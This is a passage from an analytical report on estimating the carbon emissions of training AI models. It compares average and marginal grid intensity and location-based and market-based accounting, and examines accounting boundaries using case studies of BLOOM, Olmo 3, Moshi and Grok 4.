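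Much of the research on scheduling uses marginal values for this reason. *CATS* (2026), which simulates carbon-aware scheduling in AI data centres, uses them throughout and warns that averages can mislead a scheduler. In the grid above, a scheduler using only the average would calculate that a run adds 0.12 tonnes per MWh, when it adds 0.40. University of Edinburgh Business School (2025) describes a study of 29 European electricity markets in which the two measures differed enough to make averages an unreliable substitute for marginal values when estimating the effect of shifting demand.

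Nobody can check marginal values, because a grid operator can meter what each power station produced but cannot observe what it would have produced without the training run. The values therefore come from models. Electricity Maps' *Optimizing electricity consumption with a marginal signal* points out that PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, publishes its own marginal figures but declines to guarantee their accuracy. Marginal intensity is also harder to plan around than average intensity. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared the same day in two successive weeks of January 2023 and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern both times, while marginal intensity differed greatly.

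*Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) argues that marginal intensity is a poor metric even for its intended purpose, and favours averages for accounting because they are transparent and verifiable. Electricity Maps, which sells average-intensity data and so has an interest in the outcome, reports that shifting demand according to marginal data from its competitor WattTime increases the carbon footprint in Denmark and Poland. If Electricity Maps judged the footprint by averages, as it recommends elsewhere, the result only confirms that the two measures disagree.

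The usual marginal figure describes only how existing power stations respond over the next few minutes or hours. It doesn't account for new power stations, but a data centre that will draw power for twenty years may cause someone to build one, which could be a wind farm or a gas plant.

Average intensity seems the better choice for reporting a footprint, with hourly values if the run was short. Corporate rules also require averages; under the guidance quoted in Electricity Maps' *About marginal emissions*, companies may not use marginal factors in a location-based total. Marginal intensity is in principle the right quantity for deciding when or where to train, but a saving that appears under both measures is much safer to rely on.

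### How much place and time matter on a commercial cloud

Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) reported the most detailed test with real training runs in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*. They recorded the GPU electricity use of 11 training runs and combined it with WattTime's marginal emissions data for 2020, at five-minute intervals, for 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine were in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia.

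"Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances" found that region affected emissions most. Training a small version of the language model BERT took 36 hours on eight V100 GPUs and used 37.3 kWh. This would have emitted about 7 kg of CO2 in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest, and the month made little difference in any region. The largest model studied, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, ran for eight days on 256 A100s and used 13.8 MWh, completing only 13% of its training. The full training run would have emitted an estimated 21 to 78 tonnes, depending on the region.

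These marginal values differ by a factor of less than four, while the averages for Sweden and Estonia differ by a factor of 61. The contrast arises partly because the regions are different and partly because one comparison uses marginal emissions and the other uses averages. Sweden's average is very low because most of its electricity comes from hydro, nuclear or wind. Even on a clean grid, the plant that meets extra demand often burns fossil fuel, so marginal values tend to vary less between regions.

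The start time had a smaller effect. For a BERT fine-tuning job of about six hours in the Central US region, starting at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised emissions by up to 8%. Dodge and colleagues then let each job either wait up to 24 hours for the start time with the lowest emissions or pause whenever the grid's carbon intensity was high. The table gives the average reduction in emissions across all 16 regions.

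| Training run | Length | Best start within 24 hours | Pausing, up to 24 extra hours | Pausing, up to double the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-201 (small image classifier) | under half an hour | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6-billion-parameter transformer | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

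A half-hour job can fit inside the cleanest part of the day, and delaying its start cut emissions by up to 80% in the West US region. An eight-day run passes through every hour of the day eight times whenever it starts, so delaying it cut emissions by less than 1.5% even in the best region. Pausing the eight-day run cut emissions by up to about 25% in the best region, but this required doubling its length to 16 days.

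These savings are upper limits for long runs, because Dodge and colleagues chose when to pause with hindsight, while forecasts covered only the next 24 hours. They also assumed that a paused job uses no energy. Judging by the idle and training power that Latif and colleagues measured, leaving servers idle for eight of the 16 days would add about 23% to the run's electricity use, all of it in the dirtiest hours. That would cancel the average saving of 11.4% and probably most of the 25% saving. Pausing helps only if the machines do other work in the meantime or the operator switches them off.

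### Location-based and market-based accounting

Most companies that report their emissions follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards whose 2015 guidance covers emissions from purchased electricity, known as "scope 2" emissions. According to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the guidance requires two totals. The location-based total uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based total depends on what the company has bought, such as a contract with a wind farm or certificates that each represent a quantity of renewable electricity.

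Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card has both totals for the three language models in the Llama 3.1 family.

| Model | GPU-hours | Location-based emissions | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 420 tonnes | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 tonnes | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 tonnes | 0 |
| Total | 39.3 million | 11,390 tonnes | 0 |

Meta reports the zeros because it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, but the GPUs still drew power from local grids. At their rated 700 watts, 39.3 million GPU-hours use 27,510 MWh. The location-based total therefore implies about 0.41 kg per kWh, including any allowance for data-centre overhead, which is the intensity of a grid that burns a lot of fossil fuel.

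Market-based totals are useless for comparing these models, since the largest took 21 times as many GPU-hours as the smallest and both totals are zero. They are also useless for comparing generations. Meta's model card for Llama 4, in a copy kept by the document tracker ConductAtlas, lists 1,999 tonnes of location-based emissions and again zero market-based emissions.

Supporters of market-based accounting argue that it gives companies more reason to pay for clean electricity. In a location-based total, a company that pays for a new wind farm gets no credit beyond the farm's small effect on the grid average. *Greenhouse Gases Resulting from Grid-Connected Electricity Demand* (Dunkle Werner and Levinson, 2025) notes that electricity mixes on the grid and that nobody can trace it from a generator to a buyer. Supporters see contracts as a reasonable way to divide up the clean supply.

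The main objection is that a purchase may not reduce emissions. Dodge and colleagues write that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy." The certificate can come from a plant that was already running, or from a grid with no connection to the data centre. With annual matching, a company can also buy surplus solar power from June and count it against electricity it used on a winter night.

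Market-based totals also match the grid's emissions only if other customers don't count the clean power that certificate holders claim. In the earlier example grid, suppose some customers buy certificates for 5,000 of the 7,000 clean MWh. All 1,200 tonnes must then be assigned to the other customers' 5,000 MWh, which gives 0.24 tonnes per MWh, twice the grid average. This is the "residual mix" rate. If those customers use the grid average of 0.12 instead, half of the grid's emissions are not counted.

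The location-based total is more informative for a training footprint because it reflects how much electricity the run used and where it took place. However, it depends on the quality of the grid average and ignores any real investment the developer has made in new clean power, which the developer can describe separately.

### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The rules for market-based accounting are being revised. A draft put to public consultation from October 2025 to January 2026 would have required large organisations to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and to buy certificates only from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. It would also have required location-based totals to use the most precise carbon intensity figure that is free, public and credible.

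*Hourly Matching* (Nellissery and Todea, 2026) reports that nearly 1,100 responses came from 56 countries, and that 70% of respondents expressed little or no support for the hourly matching requirement. Companies worried about cost and audits, and many argued that stricter rules would shrink the voluntary market for clean power. Supporters replied that demand finances new plants only if the rules tie each claim to a time and place. Some also wanted the rules to favour newer plants.

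The standard's board discussed both positions on 14 July 2026. In an informal poll, a large majority favored developing two separate market-based metrics, each with its own requirements and permitted claims (minutes, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). Whether companies would have to report both is still undecided. Under a parallel proposal, they would report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions in separate statements.

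GHG Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. It plans another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). Until then, the 2015 guidance applies, and a developer can still report zero emissions by annual matching.

The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate goals, is also pushing for hourly data. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation each hour. Its new standard leaves the matching itself optional for now, according to Trellis' *GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*.

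### Gas burned on site

Some data centres generate their own electricity, as xAI did with gas turbines at the site where it trained Grok 4. A grid average is then the wrong number for that share of the power. The emissions depend on the fuel and on how efficiently the plant turns it into electricity:

carbon intensity = CO2 per kWh of heat ÷ efficiency

Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 kg of CO2 per kWh of heat. A simple turbine that is 35% efficient therefore emits about 0.57 kg per kWh of electricity, while a large combined-cycle plant, which also uses the exhaust heat, might reach 57% and emit 0.35 kg. These figures exclude leaks from wells and pipelines, and methane that passes through the engine unburned. If the operator meters the gas, it can calculate the CO2 from combustion without knowing the plant's efficiency, by multiplying the fuel burned by its emission factor.

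Using on-site gas turbines avoids most of the complications of grid power. The same plant meets extra demand by burning more gas, so average and marginal intensity are nearly equal and the time of day hardly matters. On-site emissions fall under scope 1 rather than scope 2, as Zero Carbon Analytics' *Hourly matching of scope 2 emissions can further incentivise decarbonisation* explains. Renewable-electricity certificates apply only to scope 2, so a company cannot use them to bring its turbines' emissions to zero.

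### The same run under four intensities

One kilogram per kWh equals one tonne per MWh, so multiplying a run's energy in MWh by the carbon intensity in kg per kWh gives its emissions in tonnes. The table shows emissions for a 1,000 MWh run, about what the GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 8B would have used at their rated power.

| Source of the electricity | Intensity (kg/kWh) | Emissions of the run |
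|---|---|---|
| Cleanest Azure region in Dodge and colleagues' study (marginal) | 0.200 | 200 tonnes |
| Grids implied by Meta's location-based total (average) | 0.414 | 414 tonnes |
| On-site gas turbine, 35% efficient (combustion only) | 0.571 | 571 tonnes |
| Dirtiest Azure region in the same study (marginal) | 0.755 | 755 tonnes |

With enough certificates, the developer could report a market-based zero in every row except the gas turbine's.

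Differences of this size between grids can outweigh those between architectures. In Cortes and colleagues' experiment, the GPUs used 0.833 kWh to train ViT-B/32 and 2.579 kWh to train ConvNeXt-Tiny, so ViT-B/32 has the smaller footprint when both are trained on the same grid. But training ViT-B/32 in the dirtiest Azure region would emit 0.63 kg, more than the 0.52 kg from training ConvNeXt-Tiny in the cleanest.

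A comparison of architectures should therefore report kilowatt-hours as well as CO2e, along with the carbon intensity used, its source and year, and whether it is average or marginal. Readers can then recalculate every model's emissions for the same grid. They cannot work out how much electricity was used from a market-based emissions figure of zero alone.

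## Which work counts as training the model

A footprint also depends on its accounting boundary, the list of what it includes. A released model comes from one final training run or a short series of them, but its developers have usually trained many other models first to settle the design. Some electricity goes to keeping servers switched on, and making the hardware caused emissions before training began. No standard sets an accounting boundary for AI. Wang and colleagues note that AI training is not covered by the guidelines of the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, or by the standards for life-cycle assessment. In the three projects with the best public records, the total under the widest boundary is from about six to more than 25 times the total under the narrowest.

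### BLOOM, from the final run to the whole project

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers built it in a year-long project called BigScience and trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated its emissions under several definitions of what to count in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*.

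The narrowest boundary covers only the GPUs during the final run. They ran for 1,082,990 GPU-hours, which at their rated 400 watts comes to 433 MWh. The local grid emitted 57 grams of CO2e per kWh, so the result is 24.7 tonnes. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 would raise it to 30 tonnes.

Luccioni and colleagues measured the overhead directly. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Switching the servers on without running anything added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. They call the first two amounts "idle consumption", meaning the power that the machines draw whether or not they are computing. It added 14.6 tonnes to the carbon footprint of training. The share is similar for climate simulations, where *Energy and CO2 Footprint of Climate Model Intercomparison Projects* (2026) found that leaving out idle power understates electricity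 use by 43.5%.

BLOOM's idle figure probably counts some electricity twice. A GPU's rated power already includes its idle draw, and the 64 kW includes that draw again. The 433 MWh averages 153 kW, well above the 109 kW that training added in the measurements. If those measurements covered the same servers, 200 kW over the 118 days of training would give 568 MWh and 32 tonnes, compared with 39 tonnes in the published breakdown.

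Making the hardware added 11.2 tonnes, bringing BLOOM's total to 50.5 tonnes. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, attributes a rough doubling of BLOOM's footprint to embodied emissions, but more than half of that increase came from idle power.

All of these figures describe a single training run. BigScience's experiments on Jean Zay took 3.46 million GPU-hours in total, and the final run accounted for 31% of the hours and 37% of the electricity. Training a trial model with 104 billion parameters emitted 15.2 tonnes, and evaluating the models emitted 2.5 tonnes.

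| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Final run, GPUs only | 24.7 |
| Final run, with idle power | 39.3 |
| Final run, with idle power and hardware | 50.5 |
| Whole project, GPUs only | 66.3 |
| Whole project, with idle power and hardware | about 140 |

The published figure for the last row is 123.8 tonnes, which seems to be a mistake. Luccioni and colleagues calculated 73.3 tonnes of idle and embodied emissions for the whole project, then added them to the final run's 50.5 tonnes instead of the project's 66.3. Their sum counts the final run's idle and embodied emissions twice and omits emissions from the GPU electricity used in every other experiment.

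### Experiments and synthetic data in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first. Morrison and colleagues kept records for the whole project.

| Work included | Tonnes of CO2e | Running total |
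|---|---|---|
| Final runs of all the models | 647 | 647 |
| Development | 2,757 | 3,404 |
| Generating synthetic data | 675 | 4,079 |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4,251 |

Development here means everything the team trained before the final runs. It includes searches for hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), trials of different data mixtures, failed runs, and ablations, in which researchers remove one component and retrain to see whether it mattered. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation.

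Development took 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, and more than 91% in every later stage. The share is higher in the later stages because their final runs are short, while the team may try dozens of recipes for each. In the stage for choosing the data mixture for the end of pretraining, 97.5% of the GPU-hours went to trials. Pretraining and data mixing, the early stages, still accounted for about three quarters of all development time.

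Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development's share of the impact to the number of training stages. A model that needs only pretraining goes through one cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 went through at least six. They put development's share for the institute's earlier models at about 50%. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reads the same earlier study as attributing two thirds of the impact to the final runs, which would leave one third for development, so the rise may have been steeper than Morrison and colleagues suggest.

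Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated from financial disclosures that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of spending on research computing at three large AI companies. Olmo 3's 18% falls within that range, but the figures are only loosely comparable because a company's research budget also pays for projects unrelated to any particular released model.

Generating and filtering the synthetic data emitted about 675 tonnes, more than the final runs did. The team used existing models on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, to write training examples and filter out problems that their model already found too easy. This took 4.9 million GPU-hours, which are not comparable with the other GPU-hours because each counts an hour on half of an AMD chip. That half draws about 200 watts, while each Nvidia H100 used for training draws roughly 600. The emissions estimate is also less certain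 than the other operational figures, because it multiplies the energy used by the overhead and carbon intensity of the institute's training cluster in Texas, while Frontier is in Tennessee.

### Why reasoning models cost more to post-train

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions or reasons through problems. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the stages specific to Think used 98.5 MWh, about 17 times the 5.7 MWh used by those specific to Instruct. Generating answers for reinforcement learning took 87% of the energy used in the Think stages.

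Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check splits the work between two groups of GPUs. One group, the generator, runs the current model to write complete solutions. The other, the trainer, then adjusts the weights to make the successful solutions more likely. For Olmo 3 32B Think, the generator used seven times as much energy as the trainer, even though generating a text takes only about a third of the FLOPs of training on it.

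Generation took about eight times as long as the matching training step, so the trainer's GPUs were idle most of the time. The main reason is that a model has to generate tokens one after another, since each depends on those before it, whereas the trainer receives finished text and can process all the tokens in parallel. Think's solutions were also long, averaging more than 10,000 tokens with a limit of 32,768, and a few very long ones could hold up a whole batch.

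The size of the gap between the versions comes from how much text each produced. Think's trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, compared with 564 million for Instruct's, because Think's solutions were longer and it trained for more steps.

The generator's energy is an estimate, because every entry for it equals GPU-hours × 600 watts × the usual overhead. Even if the true draw was 400 watts, generation would still account for 82% of Think's post-training energy, and the gap between the versions would be about 16-fold.

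Think's post-training used 17 times as much energy as Instruct's, but both versions share a base model that took 1,515 MWh, so the complete sequence of final runs used only 6% more energy for Think. At 7 billion parameters, Think's post-training used only 1.8 times as much energy as Instruct's. Including trials, reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours, almost as many as the final runs of all stages combined.

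### Moshi and the cost of a new kind of model

BLOOM and Olmo 3 are text models of a well-understood type. Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, holds spoken conversations in real time, and there was no established method for building it. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* reconstructs the nine months of work on Moshi from Kyutai's logs of 3,534 training runs, plus totals for the text model Moshi builds on.

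| Work | Share of GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 4% |
| Final training | under 4% |

Kyutai discarded 42% of the runs as failures, but it stopped most of them early, and only four of them used more than a year of GPU time. The largest runs, about 13% of the total, used 89% of the computing, and just 19 runs used 30%. Checking the models' progress during training took another 10%, spread over all the categories in the table.

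The overhead varied widely within the project. Helium, the text model, has a fairly standard design, and developing and training it took about 6.5 times the resources of its final run. For the main speech model, the ratio was about 40. Developers of text models can test ideas on small models and predict how the results will scale, but Kyutai had to run more of its speech experiments at full size.

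In total, the project used 3.26 million GPU-hours and about 5.2 GWh of electricity, and emitted 319 tonnes of CO2e, of which 105 came from making the hardware. The electricity estimate assumes the GPUs drew 95% of their rated power throughout. At 70%, the total would fall by about a tenth. The 319 tonnes leaves out collecting, processing and storing the data, and some extra servers that Kyutai rented for three months. It also leaves out idle servers, on the assumption that the cloud company gave them to other customers.

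Kyutai ran most of its ablations after it had finished the model, to justify its design choices in a paper, and they used about three times as much computing as the final training. The released model would have been the same without them. They belong in the research project's footprint, but whether they belong in the model's is debatable.

### Spreading the emissions from hardware manufacture

A GPU trains many models in its lifetime, so each run gets a share of the emissions from making it:

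embodied emissions of a run = GPU-hours × manufacturing emissions per GPU ÷ hours of use in the GPU's lifetime

The manufacturing emissions should include the GPU's share of the server. For Moshi, the component estimates add up to about 5.4 tonnes for an eight-GPU server, or 679 kg per GPU. The study assumes that servers last four years and are in use 60% of the time, or 21,024 hours. Each GPU-hour therefore accounts for 32 grams of manufacturing emissions, and 3.26 million GPU-hours account for 105 tonnes.

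Both parts of the division are poorly supported. Nvidia did not publish the footprint of its GPUs, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside estimate of 150 kg per A100, which they describe as a lower bound, and the figure for a similar server. The Moshi study uses 270 kg per H100, from a report for ADEME, the French environment agency. Memory also contributes a large share of the footprint. A server of this type has 32 memory modules at about 58 kg each, which together add nearly as much as the eight GPUs.

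The lifetime and the share of time in use are assumptions too. *Green500* (2026) made the same calculation for Kuma, a cluster of 80 H100 servers, and also counted its network, storage and spare parts. It assumed six years at 100% use, which no real cluster achieves. The last column of the table shows each rate recalculated with the Moshi study's assumptions.

| Hardware | Manufacturing emissions per GPU | Assumed life and use | Grams per GPU-hour | Grams at 4 years and 60% |
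|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (A100) | 463 kg | 6 years, 85% | 10 | 22 |
| Moshi (H100) | 679 kg | 4 years, 60% | 32 | 32 |
| Kuma (H100) | 1,210 kg | 6 years, 100% | 23 | 58 |

Kuma's published rate is lower than Moshi's, but on the same assumptions it is almost twice as high. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues assumed a four-year hardware life and applied a rate of 13 grams to both the AMD and Nvidia hours. At Moshi's rate, Olmo 3's embodied emissions would be about 425 tonnes instead of 172.

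None of these rates includes the data-centre building, which *Green500* leaves out as a minor contribution. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) estimates that constructing a one-megawatt data centre emits 1,829 tonnes, and that 20 years of repairs and replacements bring the total to 2,400. Spread over 20 years at full load, that is about 14 grams per kWh. This would add only a few per cent to emissions on a typical fossil-heavy grid, but a larger share to BLOOM's, because its electricity emitted just 57 grams per kWh. The building could have added roughly 8 tonnes to BLOOM's final run.

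Embodied emissions matter most on clean grids, where electricity adds less to the total. They make up a third of Moshi's footprint in France. On the average American grid, electricity for the same work would have emitted about 2,010 tonnes, and the 105 tonnes for hardware would be only 5% of the total. A rough estimate of embodied emissions is therefore acceptable for a run in Texas, but an error in that estimate can change the result for a run in Paris or Stockholm.

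### Mistral's combined total

The largest published life-cycle figure is also the hardest to interpret. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that the company's Large 2 language model, which has 123 billion parameters, had generated 20,400 tonnes of CO2e by January 2025. The company describes this as the footprint of training the model, but adds in the same sentence that it applies "after 18 months of usage".

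Reports disagree about what Mistral's figure of 20,400 tonnes covers. *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* attributes all of it to training, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* says it covers training and 18 months of operation. The second reading is very likely right. *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, from Carbone 4, the consultancy that did the assessment, describes a scope that runs from hardware manufacture to training and inference. *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* also gives a breakdown that attributes 85.5% of the emissions to training and inference together and 11% to making, transporting and scrapping the servers.

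Training and use together produced about 17,400 tonnes, and Mistral has not published the split. It reports 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from its assistant, or 1,140 tonnes per billion answers. Without the number of answers, the training share could be anywhere from a small part of the total to most of it. The 18-month period may also include development or the use of earlier models, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off date.

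The company recommends that developers report the impact of training and of each use separately. Its assessment uses location-based electricity figures and covers more equipment than most, so it is a good estimate of a commercial model's total climate impact. But as a training footprint, the 20,400 tonnes is not comparable to Olmo 3's 647 tonnes, or even its 4,251 tonnes.

### Dividing a shared base model

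Olmo 3's two 32-billion-parameter models share a base model whose final training runs emitted 503 tonnes. Each model's carbon footprint depends on how much of the base model's emissions is attributed to it.

| Treatment of the base | Instruct (t) | Think (t) | Sum (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of both | 2 | 33 | 35 |
| Half to each | 253 | 284 | 537 |
| All of it to each | 505 | 536 | 1,040 |

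The first row gives the emissions from post-training an existing base. The last gives the emissions from producing one of the models from scratch, but adding up that figure for several models counts their shared base more than once. Splitting the base's emissions among its descendants avoids double counting, but every share shrinks when someone releases another descendant. Dividing by use has a similar problem. As *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out, developers keep the number of tokens a model serves confidential, and a model that they retire early carries more training emissions per token than they planned.

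Even the 17-fold difference between Think and Instruct depends on which stages count as post-training. Both versions were fine-tuned on worked reasoning, which used about 25 MWh at this model size. Morrison and colleagues count this stage as part of the base because it also improved Instruct's maths and coding. Counting it as post-training for both versions raises the totals to 123 MWh for Think and 31 MWh for Instruct, a fourfold difference.

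Descendants can also have a large combined footprint. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should track the emissions of all models derived from an open base. They say that Llama 3 has 146 documented derivatives, which each took between 1 and 500 GPU-hours and together took 0.5 to 3 times the base's 7.7 million GPU-hours. Their numbers do not support that total. Even at 500 hours each, 146 derivatives would take 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the base, and it would take 7,700 derivatives of that size to reach half. That many undocumented derivatives may well exist, which is a fair reason to track them, but the claim that they rival the base remains a guess.

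Synthetic data is a less visible way for one model to depend on another's training. When a large "teacher" model writes training data for a smaller "student", the student needs less training because the teacher has already been trained. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes counting the emissions from running the teacher in the student's footprint, but not those from training the teacher. It compares this with recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the reprocessing but not the original smelting. The figure of 675 tonnes for Olmo 3 follows the same rule. The rule works well when the teacher is a product in its own right. If a company trains a teacher only to produce students and never releases it, the rule would leave the teacher's training out of every model's footprint, so the students' footprints should include it.

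Architecture searches, including the one behind the 626,155 pounds of CO2 equivalent that Strubell and colleagues reported, raise the same question. A search happens once, and anyone can then train the design it found. Suppose a search uses 100 MWh and finds a design that saves 2 MWh every time someone trains it. The savings match the energy used by the search after 50 trainings, but nobody knows at publication whether there will be five or 5,000. It seems best to report the search's energy use as a separate, one-off figure, next to the saving per training, so that later users can calculate how many trainings would offset it.

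### Choosing between a narrow and a full boundary

The argument for counting only the final run is that other people can check the result. The *LLaMA* paper applied the basic equation to its own models, to BLOOM, and to OPT, a Meta model similar in size to BLOOM, using the US average carbon intensity for all of them. This gives about 183 tonnes for BLOOM, which anyone can reproduce from one published figure, the number of GPU-hours. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) compares many models in a similar way, but acknowledges that the runs it leaves out may account for at least half of the total.

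Development totals are much harder to compare, because they depend on the laboratory as well as the model. Kyutai was a new organisation that built everything from scratch, so its logs include exploratory work that an older laboratory would have done in earlier projects and not counted towards a model like Moshi. BLOOM's total covers only the experiments on one supercomputer, and some of the smaller models it includes were released in their own right, so they arguably aren't overhead. A laboratory that logs every failed run will also report a higher total for the same work than one that doesn't.

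Counting only the final training runs misses most of the emissions, and no standard multiplier can correct for this because the ratio of total to final-run compute varies between projects. The whole project took 3.2 times the GPU-hours of the final runs for BLOOM, 5.6 times for Olmo 3 excluding its synthetic data, and more than 25 times for Moshi. A final-run figure also makes a design look more efficient than it is if the design trains with little compute only after a compute-heavy search for the right settings.

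The final run is the better basis for comparing architectures, provided that the candidates had similar tuning budgets and the report states them. Counting development would mostly penalise new ideas, since a standard transformer benefits from years of tuning by other people. The full boundary, though imperfect, is the right one for judging the climate impact of a developer's work. Morrison and colleagues suggest at least publishing the final-run figure with a development multiplier beside it, which serves both purposes. For Olmo 3, the multiplier would be 4.6 GPU-hours of development for every GPU-hour of final training.

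## Published footprints and how far they can be compared

Published figures for training well-known language models range from under 5 tonnes of CO2e to about 154,000. Much of that range comes from real differences in the amount of computing, and the rest from differences in method. Some figures are developers' own measurements, while others are estimates for which outsiders had to assume the chips, training hours and electricity supply because the developer never described them.

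*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reported measured energy use for several Google models and calculated GPT-3's from data that OpenAI provided. Meta publishes figures for its Llama models. For many other models the usual source is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field that makes its own estimates. Epoch AI has estimated the footprint of Grok 4. For GPT-4, Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* cites an estimate that Kasper Groes Albin Ludvigsen made from leaked hardware details.

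| Model | CO2e (tonnes) | Electricity (MWh) | Source | Kind of figure | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2019) | 47 | 86 | Patterson and colleagues | Developer's measurement | Servers, with PUE |
| GShard-600B (2020) | 4.8 | 24 | Patterson and colleagues | Developer's measurement | Servers, with PUE |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 552 | 1,287 | Patterson and colleagues | Developer's energy data, assumed grid | Servers, with PUE |
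| GPT-4 (2023) | 5,184 | Not given | Stanford HAI | Outside estimate | GPUs only |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 12,456 to 14,994 | 51,000 to 62,000 | Ludvigsen, cited by Masley | Outside estimate | More than the GPUs |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 8,930 | About 21,600 at rated power | Meta | Developer's disclosure | GPUs, overhead unclear |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 597 | Not given | Stanford HAI | Outside estimate | GPUs only |
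| Grok 3 (2025) | 59,200 | Not given | Stanford HAI | Outside estimate | GPUs only |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 72,816 | Not given | Stanford HAI | Outside estimate | GPUs only |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 154,000 | 310,000 | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Servers and network, with PUE |

Every row leaves out hardware manufacture. The figures also exclude development work, except possibly the higher GPT-4 range. Including that work multiplied the totals for BLOOM and Olmo 3 several times over. The figures also don't account for clean power purchases, which let Meta report zero market-based emissions for the same Llama run.

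GPT-3's energy figure of 1,287 MWh is close to a measurement, because OpenAI supplied the number of operations, the speed and power of its GPUs, and the data centre's PUE. Patterson and colleagues did not have the site's carbon intensity, so they used the US average of 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh. The emissions figure of 552 tonnes could therefore be well off even if the energy figure is right.

GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same emissions in the table, but GPT-3's figure includes the whole server and the data centre's overhead, while DeepSeek-V3's covers only the GPUs. Multiplying DeepSeek-V3's figure by 2.09, the factor Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3, would bring it to roughly 1,250 tonnes, more than twice GPT-3's.

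### Two estimates for Grok 4

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the largest published training footprint, and the two estimates of it differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI starts with 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. It inferred this from details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up for the next model. The energy is then

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 GWh

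The 0.7 kW is the H100's rated power, and 0.75 is roughly the share of peak power that training typically draws. The factor of 2.03 accounts for hardware other than GPUs, and 1.2 is the PUE. Epoch AI rounds the result to 310 GWh. For emissions, it uses a general figure for natural gas, 0.49 kg per kWh, because gas turbines supplied most of the power at xAI's Memphis site. Multiplying the unrounded energy by this figure gives 154,000 tonnes.

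Stanford HAI does not show its calculation for Grok 4, but an appendix describes its general method. Stanford HAI uses the rated-power calculator by Lacoste and colleagues, takes GPU-hours from Epoch AI's database or the model's technical paper, and substitutes an older chip, the A100, for the H100. The A100's rated power is 400 watts, so 246 million GPU-hours use 98.4 GWh. At a carbon intensity of 0.74 kg per kWh, that gives exactly 72,816 tonnes.

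That intensity is inferred from the total. The H100's 700 watts at about 0.42 kg per kWh would give nearly the same answer, but the appendix names the A100. Either way, the rate is 0.296 kg per GPU-hour. The rate seems right because dividing the Index's 59,200 tonnes for Grok 3 by it gives a round number, exactly 200 million GPU-hours.

| Step | Epoch AI | AI Index, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 246 million | 246 million |
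| Power per GPU | 0.525 kW | 0.4 kW |
| Factor for other hardware | 2.03 | None |
| PUE | 1.2 | None |
| Electricity | 315 GWh | 98 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 0.49 kg/kWh | 0.74 kg/kWh |
| Emissions | 154,000 t | 72,816 t |

If the reconstruction is right, the Index's energy figure is less than a third of Epoch AI's, but its carbon intensity is 50% higher, which offsets part of the difference in emissions. An intensity of 0.74 is above even the Indian grid's average and too high for a site that runs on gas. Epoch AI's estimate is better because it counts the whole facility and is based on the fuel that xAI burned.

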